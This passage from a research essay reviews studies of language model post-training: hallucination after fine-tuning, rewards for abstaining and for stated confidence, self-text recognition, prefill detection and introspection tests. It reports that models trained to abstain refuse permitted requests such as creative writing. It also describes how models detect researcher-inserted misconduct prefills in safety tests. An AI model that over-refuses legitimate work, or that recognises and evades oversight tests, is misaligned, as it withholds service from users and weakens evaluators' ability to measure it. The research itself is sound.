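The model learned unknown facts slowly, and most of the damage came once it had learned them. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions absent from the training data. A model can learn a new fact if developers update all of its weights, as a reader of Goldberg's post had objected, but in this experiment the model also lost many old facts.

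Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. In one multiple-choice experiment with Llama 2 7B, the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, while those to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. The trained model learned this pattern and, on unfamiliar test questions, moved toward an even split between B and C.

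This habit can be useful. When Kang and colleagues labeled the unfamiliar examples "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of these labels on random examples, so that the labels no longer matched what the model knew, it gave that answer equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

Gekhman and colleagues ran a similar test with a dataset in which half of the facts were unknown to the model. When they replaced the answers for those facts with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7 percent of the test questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 43.0 to 61.8 percent. Out of every 100 questions, correct answers fell from 43 to about 36, and wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22.

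### Guessing or forgetting?

The loss of known facts may have a different cause from the one Schulman proposed. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If learning unfamiliar facts teaches a general habit of making things up, both kinds of name should cause a similar loss of known facts.

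After the model learned a million facts about invented places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 points. When random identifiers replaced the names, accuracy fell by at most 4 points, although the model learned those facts just as completely. In a test with 10,000 facts and varying amounts of random text mixed into the names, the drop in accuracy grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like real ones. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan toward Greece.

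In a test with real facts, a KL penalty kept the model close to a frozen, lightly trained copy of itself. This cut the forgetting of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as it did without the penalty. The penalty used the fixed training text, so the model did not have to generate any text.

These results weaken the premise about guessing but don't refute it. Kaplan and colleagues measured facts that the model had known, while Schulman worried about questions it could never have answered. For those questions, the experiments of Kang and colleagues still support the argument.

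Models can also learn to make up facts before any fine-tuning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a base model trained on error-free text should still make some up. If 20 percent of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once, the paper's analysis leads us to expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

### When a guess pays

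Training a model on its own answers gives it feedback on its guesses, but that feedback depends on the reward. In RLVR, a right answer commonly gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0. A model that is right with probability p then averages a reward of p by answering and 0 by saying it doesn't know, so guessing gets more reward whenever p is above zero.

If a wrong answer instead costs c, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average. This is more than the zero for "I don't know" only if

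$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The model should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure if c = 1, more than 75 percent sure if c = 3, and more than 90 percent sure if c = 9.

In each update, OLMo 3's training weights every rollout by its reward minus the group average. Suppose a model writes eight rollouts for a question it can't answer. In seven it guesses, getting one right by chance and six wrong, and in the other it says it doesn't know.

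| Rollout | Weight if wrong answers earn 0 | Weight if wrong answers cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The lucky guess | +0.875 | +1.625 |
| Each of the six wrong guesses | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| "I don't know" | −0.125 | +0.625 |

Without a penalty, training makes the honest answer less likely, exactly as it would a wrong one. With the penalty, training makes the honest answer more likely, and the weights of the seven guesses add up to −0.625. The lucky guess still gets the largest boost, so the model needs many questions to learn not to guess.

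Kang and colleagues confirmed that the reward matters by training two models with reinforcement learning, giving 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. One model also received −3 for "I don't know", and it guessed on unfamiliar questions. The other received 0 for "I don't know", which made answering worthwhile only above 60 percent confidence, and it increasingly declined unfamiliar questions. Both models trained on their own samples, so on-policy training alone was not enough to discourage guessing.

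Human ratings don't necessarily supply the right reward. Another reader of Goldberg's post pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, where models hallucinated more after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) than after SFT alone. A third replied that this held only for the largest model. Schulman acknowledged that RLHF rewards what people find convincing. A ranking of two answers also doesn't show how much worse a false answer is than a cautious one.

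Public benchmarks can favor guessing too. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine score answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. A developer who uses these scores to choose between models will tend to select the better guesser, even if the training penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the required confidence and the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust to them.

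A suitable reward also achieves nothing if the model never writes "I don't know", because training has no such rollout to reinforce. Goldberg suggested teaching the phrase through SFT first. Schulman similarly thought that imitation could teach a model to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning could teach it when to. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) compares training with and without this first step on medical questions. One model goes straight to reinforcement learning, another first learns to say "I don't know" to a random 30 percent of questions, and a third learns to say it where the base model was wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that earlier researchers ran into this exploration problem in open-ended tasks.

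### Rewarding stated confidence

A fixed penalty teaches a single threshold, but a user may need more certainty for a medical question than for a quiz. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore had the model give a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. The reward is

$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer that is right with probability p, the average reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and an honest confidence. If it is right 30 percent of the time, an honest 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, while claiming 0.9 earns −0.27.

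The more familiar logarithmic penalty would not work as a direct replacement for the squared one. In the same example, the model would score about −0.31 for reporting its honest confidence, and it could do better by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, on these questions and on six other datasets.

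| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary RLVR made the model's confidence less accurate on other tasks, even though the model had trained on thousands of its own right and wrong answers. The new reward improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Unlike the RLVR model, the model trained with the new reward also stated its confidence during training.

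The separate confidence model came close. Damani and colleagues trained it on answers from the finished RLVR model, labeled right or wrong, so it needed samples from that model but not a continuous supply of them. They suggest that updating confidence estimates while the model improves may make them more robust, but the remaining gap could also come from reasoning about uncertainty before giving a number, or from using one model both to answer and to estimate confidence. This comparison doesn't show whether the number reflects access to an internal state.

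### Asking the model before writing the data

The weakest part of the 2023 argument is the claim that developers can't know what a model knows, because they can test the model with questions. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used this kind of test to make SFT data in *Stick to What You Know*. They started with 3,468 prompts and human-written answers. GPT-5-mini split each answer into claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. The base model, Qwen3-4B, then answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and at most two got a contradicting one. About 79 percent of the factual claims passed. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the answers without the claims that failed, or wrote a refusal if too little was left.

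After ordinary SFT on the original answers, 36.0 percent of the claims in the model's biographies of 500 people had support in Wikipedia. After SFT on the rewritten answers, 56.2 percent of the claims had support. The model also refused to write 252 of the biographies, up from 4. Supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, while unsupported claims fell from roughly 9,000 to roughly 2,000.

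A second experiment varied only which factual claims stayed in the training answers. The prompts and the number of refusals, 302, were the same each time.

| Known claims among the factual claims in training | Supported claims in biographies | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

The refusal examples had almost no effect when the other answers contained facts the model didn't know. Schulman's argument predicts this result, but the result also shows that a fixed dataset can avoid the problem. The model has to provide samples once, before training, and doesn't need to train on its own text.

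Becker and colleagues also tested FLAME, which replaces human answers to factual questions with unchecked answers from the base model. Only 34.0 percent of claims in the resulting biographies were supported, slightly fewer than after training on the human answers. The base model makes things up too, and SFT on its answers trains it to repeat what it made up.

Becker and colleagues also measured the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct model after each stage of training. The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 30.7 percent after SFT to 45.7 after DPO and 51.8 after RLVR, while refusals rose from 9 to 200 and then 229. Most of the change came with DPO, before OLMo 3 had trained on its own outputs. On a broader set of topics, the supported share hardly changed (77.9, 76.6 and 78.5 percent), so the model may mainly have learned to decline questions about obscure people.

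Such caution has drawbacks. The Qwen model that trained on rewritten answers refused 66.3 percent of questions about invented concepts instead of 43.9 percent, but more of its refusals were mistaken. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes the same problem more generally, noting that fine-tuning models to abstain can leave them too cautious or still prone to hallucinate.

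A reward model can also benefit from one round of samples. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models to score the factual accuracy of long answers, one on answers from GPT-3.5 and the other on answers from Llama 2, the model it was built on. Most of Llama 2's claims about unfamiliar subjects are false, so the reward model trained on its answers learned to give low scores to claims it couldn't assess. GPT-3.5 often gave correct details that the other reward model couldn't verify, so that one learned to score unfamiliar claims highly. Reinforcement learning with the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers produced biographies in which 53 percent of facts were true, compared with 64 percent for the one trained on Llama 2's. For plot summaries, the figures were 54 and 80 percent. Both reinforcement learning runs used fresh samples, so the difference came from the reward models' fixed training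 data.

It is less clear how often developers need to repeat the probing. *KARL* (2026) criticizes R-Tuning, an earlier method that probes a model and relabels uncertain questions "I don't know", because its labels are static and apply only to that model. Training can make a model forget facts or recall them more reliably, so the labels may become outdated. *REIN* (2026) instead samples several answers from the current model during training and treats a question as answerable if at least one is right. *TIAR* (2026) describes the same rule for building a fixed dataset. Under this rule, lucky guesses can count as knowledge. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 90 percent chance of being right at least once in eight tries, so almost every such question would count as known. A stricter test of knowledge could correct this error, but sampling new answers during training would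 not.

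## Recognizing one's own text

The imitator in the game with the prize and the frog goes wrong because it treats its own choices as if an expert had made them. To avoid this mistake, a language model has to distinguish text it wrote from text it is reading.

A model's initial training gives it little reason to recognize its own text. The model predicts documents by millions of writers, and its predictions never become part of those documents. On the simulator view of language models, this produces a system that can continue a text as any of those writers would, without being one of them. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, point out that when such a model generates text, its outputs are added to its inputs with nothing to distinguish the two. They compare this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people can't tell their own actions from outside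 influences.

Unlike a model that only imitates fixed data, a model that acts has to continue from whatever it writes. If it treats its outputs as its own, it can settle on a plan and be more certain about what comes next. Kulveit and colleagues predicted that models would become more self-aware as developers fed the effects of the models' outputs back into training. They compare this to a person trying to find themselves on dozens of security cameras, who can look for their own hair color but can also wave a hand and look for the movement.

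If they are right, recognizing one's own text is a skill that on-policy training should teach and imitation should not.

### Lower entropy on a model's own answers

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) builds on earlier experiments in which G. and Jack Lindsey looked for this skill in the probabilities that models assign. They measured the entropy of a model's next-token predictions on its own answers and on other models' answers to 20 open-ended questions, such as "How do vaccines work?" If a model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 98 and 2 percent, the entropy is about 0.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At 90 and 10 percent, it is about 0.33 nats.

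In five post-trained models, entropy was typically three to four times lower on the model's own answers. Base models, which have had only their initial training, showed no such gap. The gap also grew with size, from none in models with about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats at 70 billion.

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) had found much the same in Llama 2. When its chat versions continued their own text, they gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On text written by people, the chat models were slightly less certain than the base models.

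Any model assigns high probability to the text it samples, but this does not necessarily make its entropy drop as it writes. The entropy of the Llama-3.1-70B base model, for example, stays roughly flat.

To find out what drives the drop, G. and Lindsey took a context where the next-token probabilities had entropy H, appended one token and measured the new entropy H′. The surprise S of the appended token is −log of the probability that the model had given it. The relative change in entropy was roughly

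$$\frac{H'-H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

When a model samples its own tokens, S equals H on average, so the first term averages to zero. The sensitivity a was about the same for the base model reading web text, the chat model reading web text, and the chat model beginning an answer. The constant β was near zero for web text but strongly negative for answers.

Suppose that a is 0.2, β in an answer is −0.3 and the starting entropy is 1 nat (all invented values). A token with a surprise of 2 nats then raises the entropy to 1.2 nats on web text but lowers it to 0.9 in an answer. A token with the expected surprise of 1 nat leaves the entropy unchanged on web text and lowers it to 0.7 in an answer.

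Base models therefore already react to surprising tokens, and post-training adds a tendency to become more certain within an answer. Another writer's text counteracts that tendency because it contains more surprising tokens. But all the measurements for answers come from the first token, so β may partly reflect how answers begin.

The two researchers also changed the model's internal activations along directions that track surprise, and its entropy rose and fell accordingly. None of this requires the model to represent who wrote the text. According to the formula, another writer's text would have the same effect if its tokens were equally unsurprising.

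### Fixed data can start the effect

If the effect came only from training on the model's own samples, it should first appear when that training begins. The OLMo 3 checkpoints make this testable, because the SFT answers and DPO pairs came from other models and only RLVR used OLMo 3's own rollouts.

The gap between how a model responds to its own text and to other text appeared after SFT, but only in the assistant's turn of a conversation. After DPO it extended to text outside that turn, and RLVR made it larger. A model can therefore respond differently to its own outputs before it has trained on them, which rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, that the gap requires such training.

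G. and Lindsey found this surprising and offer a tentative explanation. SFT makes a model more confident about text formatted as an assistant's answer, so its own answers contain fewer surprising tokens. Because even base models become more certain after unsurprising text, the entropy falls further. DPO may extend the effect beyond the assistant's turn because it reinforces answers that people or judges prefer, whether or not they are easy to predict.

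The growth under RLVR fits the original hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own text and can lower its entropy even when the rewards are random. The two researchers leave open whether on-policy reinforcement learning could produce a different kind of recognition. One could test this by training two copies of an SFT checkpoint, one on its own rewarded answers and the other on equally good answers from another model, then measuring how well each detects text that someone else inserted into its answers.

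### Deciding on a topic before writing

A model that acts can also decide what an answer will be about before starting it. G. and Lindsey gave the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-70B open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected 50 answers to each. In all eight subject areas, the chat model covered fewer topics than the base model and chose its most common topic more often.

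They then paired each open request with one that named a topic, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They took the first few tokens of the chat model's answer to the haggis request, "Haggis is", and placed them at the start of its answers to both requests. Text inserted this way is called a prefill. Entropy over the rest of the answer was higher after the open request, where the model would probably have chosen another food, than after the haggis request. This happened in all eight areas. An unfamiliar style can't be the reason, because the model had written the opening words itself.

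The base model showed the opposite pattern, presumably because the opening narrowed down a request that had left the topic open.

Li and colleagues found signs of planning across whole answers. They sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and adjusted the sampling so that the base and chat models produced equally varied text overall. In the chat models, on average, the most common ten-word sequence for a prompt appeared in 60 percent of its answers. Longer passages recurred word for word and in the same order, with more varied text in between.

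They argue that an agent has to predict its own later actions to plan, whereas a good predictor of other people's text has to preserve all the uncertainty in it. In their tests, the chat models were worse than their base models at predicting text by others, including chat data, and further training on such text did not close the gap. This supports the idea of a trade-off between predicting and acting. But they compared only base models with finished chat models, so their results don't show which stage of training causes the gap.

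### Detecting a prefill

A model may have low entropy on its own text without being able to report which text is its own. To test whether Llama-3.1-70B could do this, G. and Lindsey told it there was a 50 percent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The model had to answer a request, examine its answer and judge whether the beginning had been prefilled. In five subject areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" ranged from 0.56 to 0.99.

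As a transformer processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, and uses them when it processes later tokens. The researchers then replaced the stored results for the request "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis" and left the answer about haggis unchanged. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The swap could also make the model wrongly report a prefill when it had freely chosen its topic. The researchers caused this error by swapping in the stored results for a request about another topic. The error occurred in all eight areas for at least one timing of the swap, and in five when they made the swap at the first token of the answer.

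The swap still worked after the model had finished its answer and was about to examine it, so the model seems to compare its answer with a stored record of what it was going to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* likewise reports that models check their output against their earlier intentions.

The false alarms have a simpler explanation, since an answer about pizza doesn't fit a request to describe haggis. The prefills the model detected without any swap are harder to explain this way, because haggis is a good answer to a request to think of a food. But "Haggis is" is an abrupt way to begin that answer, and the model may have reacted to this.

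This kind of detection uses a different mechanism from the drop in entropy. When the researchers applied only the part of the swap's effect along the directions tracking surprise and entropy, the verdict didn't change. Applying the rest changed it as much as the whole swap did.

The model's stated reasons are a poor guide to the mechanism. In one transcript, it said its answer was prefilled because the first sentence was more poetic than usual. In the swaps, however, changing the stored request could change the verdict even when the wording of the answer stayed the same.

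### Surprise, style or authorship

Earlier researchers mostly showed models finished texts and asked who had written them. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed models pairs of news summaries and asked them to pick their own. GPT-4 was right 73.5 percent of the time when the other summary came from a person or one of two other models. Llama 2 was effective only at distinguishing its summaries from those written by people.

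Panickssery and colleagues found that after supervised fine-tuning on 500 labeled examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could identify their own summaries with more than 90 percent accuracy, so a fixed dataset can teach this skill. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it favored them when judging quality. The researchers use "self" only to mean that the same model wrote the text, and they don't claim that the model represents itself.

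A model could also favor its own text because the text is familiar, without recognizing it as its own. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' judgments with people's at different levels of perplexity, which is lower when a model can predict a text more easily. Most of the models they analyzed favored low-perplexity answers more than people did, and by about as much whether or not they had written the answers themselves. But Wataoka and colleagues couldn't measure perplexity for GPT-4, which had the strongest bias toward its own answers.

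Low surprise explains authorship judgments less well. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, showed a small Llama 3 model one text at a time and asked whether the model had written it. The first two columns of figures below show how often the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a person's. Guessing would give 50 percent. The last column shows how often the chat model's own text had lower perplexity than the person's.

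| Kind of text | Chat model, % | Base model, % | Own text easier to predict, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| News highlights | 57.2 | 50.0 | 80 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 61.0 | 50.3 | 54 |
| Answers based on Wikipedia | 52.3 | 49.5 | 64 |
| Continuations of documents | 65.8 | 48.5 | 99 |

The chat model did better than chance on three of the four kinds of text. In most cases it would have done even better by choosing the text with lower perplexity, but its judgments were almost uncorrelated with perplexity.

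Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model learned its own style from its outputs during post-training. Their results don't establish this, because post-training also includes imitation, which can teach a model what an assistant's answer looks like. When they trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could still distinguish its own text from human text, but it largely lost the ability to distinguish it from text by other chat models. The model may have recognized the style of an assistant more than its own.

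They also found a direction in the model's activations that controls whether it claims to have written a text. Strengthening this direction made the model claim almost any text, and reversing it made the model deny writing almost any text. Removing it cut the share of texts the model claimed from about 50 percent to under 30 percent. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, much like the answers post-training encourages.

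G. studied the same question in Llama-3.1-70B by having the model write news summaries as different characters. As the ordinary Assistant, the model gave its own summaries a 0.85 to 0.88 probability of being its own. It also classified its base model's summaries as its own. It gave a probability of 0.89 to summaries it had written as a librarian, but only 0.05 to those it had written as a pirate. It classified famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence as not its own, although it could predict them very easily, so low surprise alone can't explain its judgments.

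A comparison between characters fits the results better. When the model played a distinctive character, such as a pirate, whether it claimed to have written a text depended on how much easier the text was to predict for that character than for the Assistant. G. tried 22 other characters in place of the Assistant, and none worked as well overall. Comparing characters could explain why the model doesn't treat the predictability of a famous text as evidence of authorship, since famous texts are easy to predict for every character. But it doesn't explain how the Assistant judges its own text, because it would be comparing the Assistant with itself.

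Other tests found little or no recognition. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten models texts of about 100 or 500 words and a list of the ten possible authors. The models picked the right author 10 to 11 percent of the time, which is about chance. For the longer texts, 97.7 percent of answers named GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40 percent of the texts. When asked directly whether it had written a text, GPT-5 tended to answer "no", with the explanation that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain.

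A model's tendency to claim or deny authorship can hide an ability to recognize its own text, or suggest an ability it lacks. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested recognition of computer code. GPT-5 claimed none of 1,668 programs as its own, while Grok and Gemini claimed 58 to 97 percent, depending on the test. After correction for these tendencies, accuracy was 49.4 to 58.2 percent, where 50 percent is chance.

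Measurements inside the model avoid this problem. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that 13 of 25 open-weight models represent their own earlier messages differently from other text in a conversation. Six of the 13 still fail to recognize those messages when asked, and no model without this internal difference recognizes them. In the models where the researchers edited the difference, recognition disappeared. Because the difference concerns messages in a conversation, a model that has it may not recognize its own writing elsewhere.

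### Prefilled tests and training data

Safety researchers often use prefills to put a model in situations it would rarely reach by itself. For example, they may write the beginning of a serious act of misconduct into the assistant's earlier turns and test whether the model continues it. If the model detects the insertion, the test measures how it responds to someone else's misconduct instead of its own.

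In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recognize that inserted text is not their own. They used harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters, and kept only questions on which a model always gave the same answer. They then inserted text that argued for the other option. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 percent of these insertions, depending on whether the text was in its reasoning, at the start of its answer or in an earlier turn. It never disowned text it had written. With the most helpful instructions, it detected 95 percent of insertions in its reasoning.

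Detecting an insertion and resisting it were largely separate. Claude Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference without reporting that anyone had changed its text, and it sometimes reported the change but followed the inserted text anyway. When another model rewrote the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often but were not consistently more likely to resist it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text went against the model's preference. A model that resists without detecting the insertion may just be acting on its preferences, which many tests are meant to measure.

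In tests of misconduct, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88 percent of the inserted histories. This figure is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues had no histories of serious misconduct by the model itself for comparison. Tests on ordinary agent records showed that such figures can be misleading. Some models were more likely to claim an attempt at a software task as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 also relied on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added, and removing them changed its answers. When models only had to continue a conversation, they almost never mentioned that someone had replaced an earlier turn, though they might have detected the change if asked.

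Researchers can make detection less likely by writing prefills in the model's own style, and can ask the model afterwards whether it wrote the text. The same caution applies to the wrong replies that Sinha and colleagues planted in their running sums.

A developer can prefill a model's answer with a mistake and train the model to correct it, but the model may then be in a different internal state than it would be after making its own mistake. This difference might be one reason SFT on recorded corrections worked poorly for Kumar and colleagues, although they did not test whether the model recognized its own answers.

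## Reporting on one's own internal states and habits

Asking a model to detect a prefill tests whether it can recognize its own text. Researchers can also test self-knowledge more directly by changing the model's internal state, but not its input, and asking whether it detects anything unusual.

### The concept-injection test

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, which it passes on to the next layer. Many concepts correspond to a direction in these activations. To find the direction for "bread", researchers record the activations when the model reads "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for many other words. During the test they add the result, v, to the activations h at one layer, with a strength α:

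$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey introduced a test in which the model is told that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so in half of the trials. The model is then asked whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

The detection rate is the share of injected trials in which the model reports an injection. The false positive rate is the share of control trials, which have no injection, in which it reports one. A model that always answers yes scores 100 percent on both, so the useful measure is the detection rate minus the false positive rate. Identification, which means naming the right concept, is weak evidence by itself that a model can report its internal states, because adding the bread direction makes the model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question.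 Detection is harder to explain this way, since the word "yes" is unrelated to bread.

Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, detected and named the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. It reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. The finished Claude models had essentially no false positives. None of the base models Lindsey tested did better than chance.

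### The same pairs with and without contrast

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* looks for the training stage at which this ability appears, using the OLMo-3.1-32B checkpoints. The base and SFT checkpoints often report an injection whether or not there is one. After SFT, the detection rate is 11.5 points below the false positive rate. The DPO checkpoint is the first to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one, with almost no false positives and a detection rate 9.8 points above the false positive rate. RLVR, the only stage that trains on OLMo's own outputs, comes after DPO.

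The researchers wanted to separate the effect of DPO's new text from the effect of its penalty on rejected answers. They trained copies of the SFT checkpoint on the same 5,000 pairs from OLMo's public DPO dataset and varied only the training method.

| Training on the 5,000 pairs | Detection rate minus false positive rate, in points |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | −11.5 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
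| A different contrastive loss with a KL penalty | +14.3 |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers shuffled | +0.6 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on the preferred answers with a KL penalty | −15.6 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers reversed | −21.8 |

SFT on the preferred answers barely changed the model's performance, so the quality of those answers does not explain the improvement from DPO. Adding a KL penalty did not make SFT work, and DPO worked almost as well without its reference model, so the improvement does not come from staying close to the starting model. It also doesn't depend on DPO's particular formula, since another contrastive loss did as well.

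Shuffling keeps every answer and the form of the loss but swaps the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs. The model then reported injections about equally often in both kinds of trial, so making some answers more likely and others less likely is not enough if the choice is arbitrary. Reversing every pair kept the contrast as consistent as in standard DPO but favored the worse answers, and the model ended up below its starting point. The margins of error range from about 2 to 4 points, so the differences among the three best methods are not meaningful, but the gap between DPO and SFT is far too large to be noise.

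The subject of the pairs hardly mattered. Training on mathematics alone gave a gain of 7.8 points, and leaving out any one of the eight subject areas still gave one of at least 8.3. The model can't have learned to detect injections by copying examples of how to talk about its internal states.

The pairs were fixed, and other models had written them, so this ability doesn't require training on fresh samples. The contrast between better and worse answers made the difference. But the effect was modest. After standard DPO, the model both detected and named the concept in only 7.0 percent of injected trials, and with a β of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the benefit over chance disappeared. Applying DPO to the base version of Gemma 3 27B gave +4.6 points at best, compared with +38.2 for Google's finished model. Something else in Google's post-training supplied the rest, and the experiment doesn't show whether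 that included training on Gemma's own samples.

### A default "no"

The researchers traced the mechanism in the finished Gemma model. Late in the network, features they call gates push the model to answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. In earlier layers, just after the injection, a very large number of "evidence carriers" each respond to particular directions, more strongly as the injection gets stronger. Together they suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

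When the researchers reset the gates to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the gates' values from injected trials into control trials, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1 percent of the control trials. The gate they studied most closely showed this pattern only weakly in the base model, so post-training seems to have developed the mechanism.

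Post-training can also hide the ability. Models that learn to refuse harmful requests often also learn to deny having thoughts. Removing the direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. The effect varied a lot among the five models tested, and OLMo gained least, at most 14.6 points.

Imitation can improve detection too, if the examples depend on the model's internal state. The researchers trained a single vector, which they added to Gemma's activations in every trial. The target answer was "yes" and the concept's name when they had injected a concept, and "no" otherwise. On 100 new concepts, detection rose by 74.7 points without any false positives. Kang and colleagues' "I don't know" labels worked for a similar reason, because they matched what the model knew.

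However, neither answer in an ordinary preference pair depends on the model's activations, so it is odd that DPO on such pairs improves detection. It is unclear what the model learned from the contrast between the two answers.

### Better detection or a higher threshold

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, offer a possible answer. They disturbed the activations for one sentence by setting random entries to zero or adding random noise, rather than by injecting concepts, then asked the model whether anyone had applied a perturbation. OLMo's SFT checkpoint already answered yes more often as the disturbance got stronger. DPO made yes less common at every strength, and also for questions with no right answer, such as whether a coin flipped earlier had landed on heads. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude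 that DPO raised the model's threshold for saying yes without making it less sensitive to the disturbance.

A higher threshold could explain much of the result for injected concepts. Suppose each trial gives the model a score for how much seems wrong, and the model answers yes if the score exceeds a threshold. In this invented example, the average score is 0 in both control and injected trials, but the standard deviation is 1 in control trials and 2 in injected ones.

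| Threshold | Yes in injected trials | Yes in control trials | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 69% | 84% | −15 points |
| +2 | 16% | 2% | +14 points |

Raising the threshold turns a negative difference into a positive one, even though the model has learned nothing new about its activations. Injection probably makes answers more variable, since detection rates for 500 concepts ranged from 0 to 100 percent in the finished Gemma model. Strong injections can also garble an answer, and the judge model counted garbled answers as "no", which lowers the detection rate of a checkpoint that otherwise tends to say yes.

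The circuit in Gemma fits this reading, because its gates make the model answer "no" by default. But Fornasiere and colleagues used random disturbances, which OLMo may process differently from concepts. Researchers could settle this question by measuring how strongly each checkpoint favors "yes" over "no" in every trial, then comparing the checkpoints at the same false positive rate.

Other experiments show that information about a disturbance is present in a model before DPO. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the OLMo 3 32B base model nine sentences, disturbed the activations for one and asked which it was. The model was right 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing. Accuracy fell to 37.7 percent when they disturbed the activations a few layers later. Even in a network with random, untrained weights, a simple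 classifier that read the activations found the right sentence 37.2 percent of the time. The architecture alone therefore carries some trace of the disturbance to later tokens, and initial training can teach a model to report where it happened.

Reporting that something happened seems to be a separate step from having information about it. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions, or at none, in finished Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. A small group of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, influenced whether the model reported a change. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. Resetting the first group suppressed the report even when the later heads had information about the position. A base model may therefore have the information it needs but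 still give useless yes-or-no answers.

### What the model notices

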